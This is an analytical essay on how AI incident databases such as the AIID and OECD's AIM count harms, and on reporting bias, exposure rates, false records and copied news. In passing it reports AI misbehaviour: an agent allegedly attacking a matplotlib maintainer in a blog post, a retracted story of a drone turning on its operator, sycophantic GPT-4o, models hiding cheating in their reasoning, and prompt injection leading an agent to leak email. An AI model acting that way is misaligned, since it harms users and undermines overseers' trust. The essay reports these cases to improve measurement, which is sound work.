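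Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of what harms children most. Growing dependence on a chatbot, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems may be just as serious, but they build up in private and rarely lead to a single reportable event. Some types of harm on their list had no cases, including "desensitization" and "anxiety / distress". The missing anxiety cases may be an effect of the coding, because "emotional distress" was a separate type. The missing desensitization cases are harder to explain this way, and newspapers are unlikely to report that a child has gradually stopped being shocked by violent images.

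One example is a 14-year-old boy who killed himself in 2024 after a months-long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The dataset lists the harm as "loss of life" and includes his reliance on the chatbot only as the way the system failed. If he had been just as dependent but had not died, there would probably have been no incident to record.

The study can't show how common slow harms are, because it includes only discrete events or episodes that became public through credible reporting, which excludes most slow harms. The warning rests on a convincing argument about how news works. The 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use show that slow harms are sometimes recorded.

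### When a constant bias cancels out

Mengesha and colleagues offer a defence of biased sources. If the bias stays the same, they argue, it cancels out when researchers compare one period with another. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the true numbers of events in two years, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ the shares that reach the database. The ratio of the recorded counts is

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \frac{p_2}{p_1} \times \frac{N_2}{N_1}$$

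If robots injure 50 people one year and 100 the next, and 40% of the injuries reach the database each year, the counts are 20 and 40. Both counts are too low, but they correctly show that injuries doubled. If a fatal accident leads the news to cover robots more, and 60% of injuries reach the database in the second year, the count goes from 20 to 60 and injuries seem to have tripled.

The defence therefore works only while the share stays constant, and the share can change when journalists' interests shift or collectors change their methods. Chen and colleagues found that coverage of incidents with robots fell sharply after 2018, while reports about ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023. The AIID changed its collection methods with its Balkan searches. Mengesha and colleagues allow for such changes by assuming a "fixed measurement protocol", but researchers who use someone else's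 database cannot keep its protocol fixed or control how the press chooses what to cover.

A total can also mislead when the reported share of each type of event stays constant, because the mix of events may change. At the invented rates in the table, 10 fatal crashes and 1,000 biased credit models produce about 23 entries. If crashes double to 20 and the number of models stays the same, the true total rises by 1%, but the number of entries rises by about 37%. Comparing counts within each type of event avoids this problem.

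Mengesha and colleagues' example of chatbots and self-harm shows that the share of events that get reported can change a lot from one year to the next. They estimated that harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold, from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while matching entries rose sixfold in the AIID and almost tenfold in AIM. If the estimate is right, a harmful conversation was between three and six times as likely to lead to an entry in 2025 as in 2024. The AIID started from only two entries, so its growth figure is very uncertain, and the estimate depends on applying OpenAI's data to other companies' chatbots. All three sources show that harm increased, but the databases would have been a poor measure of the increase.

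## From incident counts to rates of harm

A city that doubles its fleet of delivery robots should expect more injuries even if the robots are as safe as before. To tell a growing fleet from a worsening one, researchers need a rate: the number of harms per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use during which a harm could occur, such as deliveries made, miles driven or conversations held. Mengesha and colleagues and Abraham and colleagues both point out that a raw count mixes three factors: how much people use a system, how often use leads to harm, and how likely a harm is to reach the record. Written as a formula,

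$$C = E \times h \times p$$

where *C* is the number of recorded incidents, *E* is exposure, *h* is the harm per unit of exposure, and *p* is the probability that a harm gets reported and recorded. The figures below are invented.

| | Deliveries | Injuries per million deliveries | Actual injuries | Share recorded | Recorded injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 50 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
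| Second year, if robots get safer | 4 million | 30 | 120 | 50% | 60 |
| Second year, if robots get more dangerous | 1 million | 100 | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Suppose delivery robots become 40% less likely to injure someone on each delivery, but make so many more deliveries that injuries rise from 50 to 120. The number of incidents reported in the news triples from 20 to 60. If each delivery instead becomes twice as likely to injure someone, the news count stays at 20 because journalists have lost interest in robots. A hospital planning its staffing needs the total number of injuries, while a regulator checking whether the robots' brakes have improved needs the rate per delivery.

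Dividing the count by exposure gives *h* × *p*, which is still not the rate of harm. Recorded injuries for the safer robots fall from 20 to 15 per million deliveries, a drop of 25%, while the true drop is 40%. The more dangerous robots stay at 20 recorded injuries per million, although their true rate doubles.

### Miles driven

The use of self-driving cars can be measured unusually well because California requires the companies testing them to report their miles. Abraham and colleagues divided incidents by those miles for December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents barely changed, falling by 0.007 a month, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They conclude that growing use, rather than declining safety, explains the number of incidents.

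This is the right calculation, but the evidence is weak. The *p*-value for the falling rate is 0.274, so a slope at least that steep would appear by chance about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant. Some of the incidents also happened outside California, but all the miles were driven there. Abraham and colleagues did not adjust for press attention because they judged the spikes in coverage after fatal crashes too brief to matter. A gradual decline in coverage of minor crashes would be harder to rule out, and it would lower the recorded rate even if the cars were no safer.

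### Incidents as a share of AI news

Most AI systems have no equivalent of a mileage report. For its monitor, AIM, the OECD uses the number of AI-related events in the news as a denominator. According to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, AIM's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026, and the average had stayed above 300 in the preceding months. In a conference talk that January, OECD (2026) reported that the absolute number was rising but that it "remains stable" relative to all AI-related events.

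According to AIM's front page, incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". The two statements may cover different periods. The front page carried the same sentence in late February 2026, when OECD listed about 13,664 incidents and hazards, and in early December, when it listed about 19,660, so it is unclear which months the fall refers to.

Dividing incident counts by the volume of AI news corrects for general press attention. Suppose newspapers cover 1,000 AI-related events in a year, of which 20 are robot injuries, or 2%. If the papers then double their number of technology journalists and cover 2,000 events, including 40 injuries, the share is still 2%. The correction works as long as journalists' interest in harm grows at the same rate as their interest in AI generally. A lawsuit over a chatbot user's suicide could break that assumption by prompting journalists to look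 for similar cases.

Dividing injuries by all AI news events does not correct for how much the robots are used. If robots make twice as many deliveries at the same level of safety, the papers report 40 injuries among about 1,020 events, and the share almost doubles. If instead the robots become twice as dangerous while product launches and other AI news triple, the 40 injuries are 1.3% of about 2,980 events, so the share falls even though each delivery is riskier. A falling share of AI news is therefore weak evidence that AI is getting safer, because the AI industry can lower the share by making more news.

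The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) applies a similar idea to types of harm. It sorts AIM's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some themes receive a growing share, some receive a shrinking share, and others come and go. The OECD cautiously describes some risks as "gaining visibility relative to others" and presents the study as a view of what the media report.

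Shares need careful reading because they must add up to 100%, so a theme's share can shrink while its incident count holds steady or rises. Self-driving cars are a likely example in the AIID. Their incident count was almost flat from late 2020 to late 2024. But since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined, according to the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). The deepfake incidents would have reduced the share for self-driving cars even if the cars had become no safer.

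### Chatbots and self-harm as a rate

For their question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure and harm separately. Exposure is the number of conversations in which US users sought support, and harm is the number of those in which the chatbot responded harmfully. They found no complete public data on either, so they built the exposure figure from partial sources:

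1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. They filled in the months between with straight lines.
2. About 18% of ChatGPT's users were in the United States.
3. ChatGPT received roughly 75% of web traffic to the main AI platforms at first and 60% later. Dividing by that share adds the users of other chatbots. For January 2024, 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75 gives about 34 million US users. By December 2025 the figure was about 243 million.
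4. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to 34 million people, that is about 51,000 a week.

Added up over each year, this comes to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

The estimate of harm is based on OpenAI's own tests of how its models respond to "challenging self harm and suicide conversations". It assumes that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these rates to each month's conversations gives an estimated 2.4 million undesired responses in 4 million conversations in 2024, and 4 million in 12 million conversations in 2025. The rate therefore fell from 60% to 33%. Someone looking only at the much steeper rise in matching database entries could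 easily have concluded that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

However, the harm figure is exposure multiplied by OpenAI's test results, so dividing it by exposure gives the test results again. The rate for 2024 is 0.60 because Mengesha and colleagues assumed 60% in every month. The rate for 2025 is an average of 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each period. The estimated numbers of users affect the rate only through these weights. If 60% had applied throughout 2025, the harm estimate would have been 7.2 million and the rate would have stayed at 0.60.

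The fall is therefore only as reliable as the tests, which have several weaknesses as a measure of real conversations. They used difficult cases, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. Models can get worse over a long conversation, and the suicides in the news often followed thousands of messages. OpenAI gave no results for models older than GPT-4o, so the figure for early 2024 is an extrapolation. The tests also covered only OpenAI's products. If ChatGPT accounted for two-thirds of the conversations in 2025 and no other chatbot had improved, the combined rate would be about 0.42. That would still be a clear fall, but it depends on OpenAI's test improvements carrying over to its users.

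Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. They assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and simulated the possible combinations. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to rising use with falling harm per conversation, 9.8% to a rising rate of harm, and 31.6% to no reliable classification. These percentages are less exact than they look, because the two factors are rough guesses and the simulation draws harm and exposure independently even though one was calculated from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out.

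### GitHub stars and Google searches

Rates are even harder to estimate for deepfakes, which are AI-generated fakes of real people's faces or voices, because nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID from March 2017 to September 2025. They used stars, which are bookmarks that users add with one click, on eight popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub as a proxy for exposure. They halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for people abandoning old tools. They used Google Trends' monthly index of worldwide searches for "deepfake" as a proxy for attention.

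They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

$$\log(\text{expected incidents}) = \log(\text{star index}) + a + b \times \text{search index}$$

Because of the first term, doubling the number of stars doubles the expected number of incidents. The last term adjusts for public interest, with *a* and *b* estimated from the data. The gap between actual and expected incidents is the "excess risk". A search for lasting shifts in this gap found that excess risk was below average for five years, rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. Raw counts did not surge until 2023. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake harm had become a permanent feature a year before the counts showed it.

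But GitHub stars measure how many programmers liked a project, not how many people used it. Someone who makes a fake video on a commercial website never has to visit GitHub. Booth reports one estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, none of which would add a star. If easy consumer apps made use grow faster than stars, the calculation would show a rise in risk when only use had risen. For example, if stars double while the number of fake videos and the number of incidents both grow tenfold, incidents per star rise fivefold, although each video is no more likely to cause harm than before.

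Google searches have a different problem because incidents cause them. A fake video of a politician makes people look up "deepfake", so adjusting for searches can remove part of the harm from the estimate along with the effect of attention. Some searchers may want to make a deepfake, which would make the index partly a measure of exposure. The index also reflects the curiosity of the public rather than that of the contributors and editors who decide what enters the AIID.

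Abraham and colleagues tried different settings, including half-lives of 6 and 12 months for the stars, and found the same two periods each time. The result therefore doesn't depend on the choice of half-life, but these checks can't show that stars track use. The explanation for the break is also doubtful. Abraham and colleagues link it to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, more than a year after the break in March 2022. They also report a large fall in risk after a TikTok policy in August 2020. Incidents were near zero at the time, so much of that fall may come from changes in stars or searches.

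They claim only that the result captures how reporting relates to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for exposure. Mengesha and colleagues, whose paper shares three authors with the deepfake study, studied the narrower question of deepfake scams and judged the trend unclassifiable. Scammers do not register their attempts, and failed scams go unreported. Their method calls for abstaining when the plausible range for an estimate spans more than two orders of magnitude, or when experts can't agree on one. Stars and searches are poor measures of use, so abstaining seems the better answer for deepfakes in general too.

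### How people cite the counts

Many people cite incident counts without a denominator. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI, does this in a section called "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". It cites Stanford University's AI Index for a rise from 149 incidents in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and takes the rise as a sign that deployment is outpacing efforts to make AI safe. It adds that the numbers are severe underestimates, which is very likely true but does not support the trend. If the database behind the figures had caught 1% of harms in 2023 and 2.4% in 2025, the count would have risen about as much with no additional harm.

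Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket* calls AIM's figures evidence of "a growing threat". It reports that monthly incidents involving AI content rose from about 50 in early 2020 to nearly 500 in January 2026. The OECD replaced its classification method during that period. The January 2026 figure is also higher than the 435 that Help Net Security gives for all AIM incidents at around the same time, possibly because one of the two counts includes hazards.

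Booth handles the AIID's numbers better. The article opens by presenting the rise in incidents as a sign of AI's potential for harm, but it also quotes the database's editor, Daniel Atherton, who attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny. The Guardian was less careful with Atherton's own words. Abraham and colleagues recount that he wrote in a 2026 blog post for the AIID that deepfake-enabled fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

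A convenient denominator can be just as misleading. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, put the growth in companies' spending on advanced AI at over 300% in 2025. The AIID's count grew by 55%, so incidents per dollar fell by more than 60%. That ratio can mislead because the count includes incidents, such as scams run with free software, that add nothing to company spending. Trout and colleagues also make a broader comparison between an index of incidents and an index of usage. They find that usage is rising substantially faster, though they consider the incident index the weaker of the two.

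A careful citation would name the database and the date of access. For AIM, it would also separate incidents from hazards such as Norway's restrictions on new data centres, which the OECD listed in November 2026. Jiao and colleagues ask readers to treat their totals as "counts of reported incidents", not as worldwide figures. A writer following that advice could report the Stanford figures this way: "The AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports, lists 362 incidents for 2025 and 233 for 2024. AI use and media scrutiny also grew, so the increase does not show that AI became more dangerous to use."

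## What reports get wrong and what they leave out

An incident rate is only meaningful if each recorded incident happened and AI contributed to it. Some records are false, so the formula for the count needs another term:

$$C = E \times h \times p + F$$

*F* is the number of entries for harms that never happened or in which AI played no part. If the press correctly reports 20 robot injuries and wrongly reports five more, the count is 25.

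False entries come from description errors, which are false or missing details in a report. Suppose a newspaper writes that a delivery robot's software steered it into a woman and broke her wrist. The article could mislead in four ways:

- The event did not happen. The woman tripped over the kerb, and the robot never touched her.
- The event happened differently. The robot hit her but only bruised her arm.
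- The report gets AI's role wrong. A remote operator was steering, so the paper wrongly blamed the software. In the opposite case, a paper blames the operator when the software was steering.
- The report leaves out the facts needed to find the cause. The software did steer into her, but the article doesn't mention whether the cameras had detected her.

If reports blamed a robot for a fall over the kerb or an operator's mistake, each would add a false injury to the count. A bruise reported as a fracture wouldn't change the count, but it would make the robots look more dangerous than they are.

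### The drone that killed nobody

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test of an AI-controlled drone. In his account, the drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final order. Because its training rewarded destroying the sites, it attacked the operator who told it not to fire. After further training taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using. The society published the story on its website, and it soon went viral, with headlines about a "killer" drone, according to DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023).

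No such test had taken place. On 2 June the society added a correction in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied running any such simulation. PolitiFact rated the story false in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed* (Tuquero, 2023). But many outlets in the Balkans never reported the correction, according to SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023). Serbia's public broadcaster had run a headline stating as fact that an American drone had killed its operator during a simulation.

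There is little reason to believe the story, because Hamilton was its source and he withdrew it. The Air Force's denial is hard to verify, since outsiders cannot inspect its simulations. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, so anyone who entered the story in a database as a test result would have recorded one officer's opinion as an experiment.

### Invented quotations about a real dispute

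In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from a GitHub user called MJ Rathbun. He identified the user as an AI agent, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. The agent then allegedly published a blog post attacking him personally.

The technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute on 13 February. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article quoted. Two days later, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracted the article and confirmed that an AI tool had made up the quotes. The reporter reportedly said he had mistaken an AI paraphrase of Shambaugh's writing for direct quotes. Ars Technica later fired him, as Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026) confirmed.

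The dispute was real even though the quotations were invented, so a count that included it would still be right. The invented quotations would matter more to a researcher studying how people react when an AI agent attacks them, because the article quoted Shambaugh reacting in words that were not his.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) handled the error well. It already had an entry for the agent's blog post, Incident 1373, and added a separate one, *Incident 1392*, for the retracted article. The new entry has five reports attached, including the retraction, and a note that refers readers to the earlier entry. The faulty article therefore raised the database's total by one. This is reasonable, since the fake quotations were a second harm to Shambaugh, but a count of AI agents misbehaving should include Incident 1373 and not Incident 1392. Atherton listed the blog post under failures of AI agents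 and the article under failures of credibility.

### A Tesla crash without Autopilot

On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, a suburb of Houston, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both men inside. Associated Press' *In fatal Tesla crash, 'no one' was driving, investigators say* (2021) reports that authorities said nobody had been in the driver's seat, because one man was found in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. A local television station reported that investigators were "100 percent certain" of this. The Verge's *Tesla claims someone was in the driver's seat in deadly Texas crash* (2021) recounts that the men's wives had reportedly heard them talking about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, minutes before the crash.

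It was reasonable to suspect Autopilot on this evidence. The Associated Press also warned that it was unclear whether any driver assistance had been on. The false detail came from the police, and journalists reported it accurately.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, instead announced in October 2021 that both front seats had been occupied (NTSB, 2021). The table compares the early suspicions with the NTSB's evidence, as reported in *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved* (Krisher, 2023) and *U.S. probe finds no evidence of Tesla Autopilot use in 2021* (Shepardson and Jin, 2023).

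| Early suspicion | NTSB's evidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody was in the driver's seat | A home security camera filmed the owner getting into it. The impact bent the steering wheel, and he apparently moved to the back afterwards. |
| Autopilot was steering | The data showed no use of Autopilot at any time since he had owned the car. The road also lacked the lane markings that Autopilot needs. |
| Cruise control was on | Cruise control could reach only about 30 mph on that road, and the car reached 67 mph. |

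NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* gives the probable cause as the driver's speeding and loss of control due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. The driver's blood alcohol was almost twice the legal limit.

The AI Incident Database still attributes *Incident 337* to adaptive cruise control (ACC). The entry's title begins "Tesla Model S on ACC", and its description says the car was "reportedly" using ACC at high speed. All nine attached reports date from 2021, and none contains the National Transportation Safety Board's findings. A 2026 version of the entry has the same nine reports.

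The mention of cruise control probably comes from an ambiguous remark by Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice president. He told investors that Tesla had done "a study with the authorities", and that cruise control "only accelerated to 30 mph within the distance before the car crash". Electrek's *Tesla releases more details about fatal crash in Texas* (2021) took him to be describing the fatal drive and suggested that the driver had tried to use Autopilot. Moravy was more likely describing a test on the same road, because the NTSB also found a 30 mph limit in testing. Even if Electrek was right, cruise control would not explain the car's high speed.

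The error also affects the entry's categories. Software classified the crash under "overreliance and unsafe use" of AI. A second version, online in 2026, added "lack of capability or robustness". According to the AI Incident Database's Japanese page for the entry, no person had corrected it. Anyone who counts incidents by category would count a drunk-driving crash as evidence of two AI risks.

### Blame before the investigation, and blame that never comes

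Some records attribute failures to AI before anyone knows the cause. In April 2026 a semi-autonomous combat drone crashed shortly after take-off in California. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California* (2026), the crash triggered an investigation into "the AI system's malfunction". The investigation was only beginning, and the cause could have been an engine or sensor failure rather than the AI.

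Reports can also wrongly clear an AI system. This error is harder to document, because a crash that nobody connects with AI never enters an AI database. The NTSB investigated fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. Its *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (2026) criticises the lack of federal requirements to record data and manufacturers' inadequate awareness of crashes involving such systems. If the manufacturer doesn't know that its software was on, a journalist could easily report the crash as an ordinary one.

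A company's denial does not establish what happened either. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said within days of the Spring crash that the data recovered so far showed Autopilot had not been engaged. He was right, but readers had no way to check, so they could not have distinguished his statement from a false denial.

### Error rates in records of protests and wars

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Researchers who study protests and wars have measured error rates for databases built from news.

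*Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (Wang et al., 2016) compared two systems that automatically extract events from news articles: GDELT, which is public, and ICEWS, which was developed for the US government. Across Latin America, the average correlation between their protest counts was only 0.317. Their counts agreed more closely in countries that the Western press covers more, such as Brazil, and during large surges in protest.

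Wang and colleagues also used GDELT's links to the original articles to check whether the recorded protests were real. Only 21% of GDELT's protest records referred to real protests, according to Northeastern University. ICEWS was more accurate, but duplicate records inflated its count.

Most of GDELT's false records probably arose because software misread articles, not because journalists invented events. For example, the software could record an article about the anniversary of a march as a new protest. When real events are rare, false records can outnumber real ones even if the software misreads only a small share of articles. Suppose 20 of 1,000 articles describe a new protest. If the software finds 18 of these and wrongly accepts 7% of the other 980, it records 87 protests, of which only 21% are real.

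AIM has the same difficulty, because few AI-related clusters become entries. But the 21% is not an estimate of AIM's accuracy, since today's language models are far better at interpreting text than the software of a decade ago.

In *On the Accuracy of Media-based Conflict Event Data*, Weidmann (2015) matched news-based records of violence in Afghanistan in 2008 and 2009 with military records of the same events, and compared their location and severity. About 80% of the events had taken place within 50 km of the location in the news-based data. An average Afghan district is about 50 km across, so the data can usually identify the right district but not the right village.

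This result doesn't cover invented events, because they would have no match in the military records. It also depends on those records being accurate, and soldiers can make mistakes too. Still, an attack's location is relatively easy to establish. Witnesses to a car crash can name the street, but they can't see whether the driving software was on, so reports are probably wrong about AI's role more often than about where an incident happened.

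### Missing causes

A report can be accurate in every detail and still not explain why an AI system failed. Suppose an AI agent with access to someone's email sends private data to a stranger. A journalist can confirm the leak without learning what caused it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the possible causes into three groups:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent. The developer may not have filtered incoming text for malicious instructions.
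- Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in a web page that the agent read.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. It may have misunderstood what the user wanted.

To tell these apart, investigators need three kinds of information. Activity logs show what the agent received and did, and sometimes its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. System documentation and access to the system itself show how the developers trained and instructed the agent. Details of its tools, such as a browser or an email account, show what it could do and whether something else had failed. Ezell and colleagues want developers and the companies that use agents to keep this information and give it to investigators on request. Public databases usually lack it, partly because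 much of it is sensitive.

In the dispute over matplotlib, for example, the agent may have decided by itself to attack Shambaugh, or someone may have told it to. The blog post would look the same either way, but the agent's instructions and logs could show which happened.

Even complete access doesn't always reveal what caused an incident. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively. Ezell and colleagues note that the company could say only that several changes that each seemed beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. A model's chain of thought can also mislead, because models that are penalised for writing about cheating may learn to hide it.

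Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared the fields used by three AI incident databases and found that they focused on observable features, such as sector and location. Finding the underlying causes of an incident may require the system's inputs, outputs and training data. It also requires a log of later changes, since the developer may have retrained the system by the time anyone investigates.

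The AIID has tried to fill the gap by collecting official responses from the companies involved. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, only 5.8% of new incidents had received one by March 2025. A response counts even if it only acknowledges the incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka contrast this with the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, a test vehicle operated by Uber. Regulators published detailed investigations of that crash, and a researcher identified 24 sources of risk from the public material.

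Richards, Benn and Zilka argue that news reports are better evidence of how people respond to a failure than of its technical cause. They studied 962 incidents and found that knowing who was responsible did not necessarily lead to more accountability. Large technology companies that had both built and operated a system often gave no formal response. Deepfakes by unknown makers produced the greatest demand for new laws. They also found tentative evidence that organisations received more substantial responses than individual victims.

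These findings are useful, but only 48 of the incidents had a tagged response, and the news may have missed other responses. The retracted Ars Technica article shows that reports can also be wrong about people's reactions.

### Counting allegations

The AIID's editors can fairly answer complaints about unproven entries by saying that they never claimed the entries were proven. Atherton describes the entries as a snapshot of the public record, and the first 26 titles in his list for February to April 2026 all contain a word such as "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purported". Contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred, and the database was originally meant to help people learn from past mistakes.

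An unproven story can serve that purpose. A carmaker could use the first reports from Spring to test what its software would do if a driver climbed into the back seat, even though this driver did not do so before the crash.

This caution is easily lost when someone counts the entries. Atherton's largest category, scams using synthetic media, has "22 IDs", a count that doesn't show that the individual titles are hedged. None of the fields that Turri and Dzombak list for the three databases records whether anyone had confirmed the account. A researcher would therefore have to check each case separately, and for the Spring crash would not find the mistake even by reading the attached reports.

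A researcher can accurately say that a database lists 22 reported AI scams, but needs more evidence to say that AI was used in all 22. Checking a random sample of the entries could provide some. Suppose a database has 100 entries about crashes with driver assistance on, and investigation files for 20 of them, chosen at random, show that it was off in four. The best estimate is then that it was on in 80 of the 100 crashes, although with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from 56 to 94.

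## When many reports amount to one source

Few database entries have an investigation file to check them against, so researchers often rely on how many outlets reported the event. Polymarket's "consensus of credible reporting" and AIM's rule of assigning each cluster its most common class both treat agreement between reports as evidence. The classic argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who worked out in 1785 when a majority vote is more reliable than one person's judgement.

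The majority of reports is more reliable than any single report if each report is more likely right than wrong and the reports err independently. Independence means that a mistake by one outlet makes a mistake by another no more likely. Under these conditions, the majority's reliability grows with the number of reports.

Suppose five outlets report on whether a delivery robot broke a woman's wrist, and each has an 80% chance of being right. The chance that at least three of them are right is

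$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.94$$

If four of the outlets copied the fifth, all five are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 80% of the time. The benefit also disappears if just three of the five print the same article, because those three always form the majority, even if the other two report independently.

The premise that each report is more likely to be right than wrong can also fail. If each report has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five independent reports is right 32% of the time, less often than a single report. Early reports on whether driving software was on before a crash could be that unreliable.

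### The effective number of reports

Most reports are neither fully independent nor exact copies. To see what partial dependence does, suppose *n* outlets each estimate how fast the robot was moving. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two outlets have correlation ρ. The variance of the average estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right]$$

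The first term in the brackets adds up the *n* separate variances, and the second adds the covariances between outlets. An average of *m* independent estimates would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reports:

$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 50 reports and a correlation of 0.5, *m* is 50/25.5, or about two. A thousand reports would barely raise it, because *m* can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two here.

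The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for yes-or-no reports. Suppose 50 outlets all copy one article for half of their stories and investigate the other half separately. The correlation between their errors is 0.5. If each report is right 80% of the time, the majority is right on 80% of the copied stories and almost all of the others, or about 90% overall. The majority of three independent reports would be right about as often.

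In October 2025 the AI Incident Database had about 5,300 reports for 1,200 incidents, according to Abraham and colleagues. Incidents involving self-driving cars averaged 7.5 reports each, and those involving deepfakes averaged 3.8. If the correlation between reports of the same incident were 0.5, these would be equivalent to about 1.8 and 1.6 independent reports, so the car incidents would be only slightly better confirmed. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for these reports.

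### Where the copies come from

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured copying in 200,000 English-language articles from 6,877 outlets. Its software split the start of each article into overlapping five-word sequences and linked articles from different outlets that shared most of these sequences. It found a near-copy for 18.9% of the articles. Most groups of copies involved only two outlets, but 165 involved 11 or more.

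They then classified 150 of the linked pairs by cause:

| Cause | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both outlets carried the same news agency story | 52 |
| The outlets had the same owner and shared content | 40 |
| An outlet licensed the article from another provider, such as a radio network | 22 |
| Both reproduced the same press release or statement | 8 |
| One outlet republished the other's article | 1 |
| False match, caused by shared text such as login notices | 27 |

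An AI assistant drafted these labels, but two of the researchers checked 100 pairs without seeing its answers and agreed with each other on every pair about whether the dependence was real. The share of copied articles stayed at 18.9% after the researchers removed the login notices and similar repeated text that had caused false matches. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many articles' matches were missing from it. The articles date from 2017 to 2019, so they can't show how AI has changed copying since.

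Readers may not notice the copying. *Different Spirals of Sameness* (2019) describes Horne and Adalı's earlier study of 92 news sources, in which outlets often copied articles word for word but gave them new headlines. The copies would look like separate stories to a researcher skimming search results.

Reports can also share an error without sharing any text. After the Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, journalists at different outlets could each have called the investigators and repeated, in their own words, the same false statement that nobody was in the driver's seat. Shared assumptions can have the same effect. If technology journalists generally expect Autopilot to be involved when a Tesla crashes, several may suspect it in the same crash for the same poor reason. Software that compares wording would miss both kinds of shared error, so the 18.9% figure measures only copied text.

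### Articles written by AI

AI makes it easy to reword articles, so copying is even harder to detect. Metales and colleagues had three language models rewrite 200 articles while keeping every fact, name and number. Their software had detected 92% of reprints that were only shortened and stripped of their agency credit, but it detected none of the 600 AI rewrites.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,000 articles that about 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. A commercial detector, Pangram, flagged 9.1% of them as partly or fully AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but the detector flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before ChatGPT could have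 had much influence, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the result.

Russell and colleagues also found invented or false claims in 41 of 100 articles flagged as fully AI-generated and in 5 of 100 classed as human-written. If two newspapers' AI tools each invent something, the inventions will probably differ, and a careful reader could notice the conflict. The errors become correlated when the tools work from the same faulty press release, or when other outlets copy one newspaper's invention. Even a human-written article may contain AI text, such as a quotation in the Calexico Chronicle that a source had probably generated with AI before sending it to the reporter.

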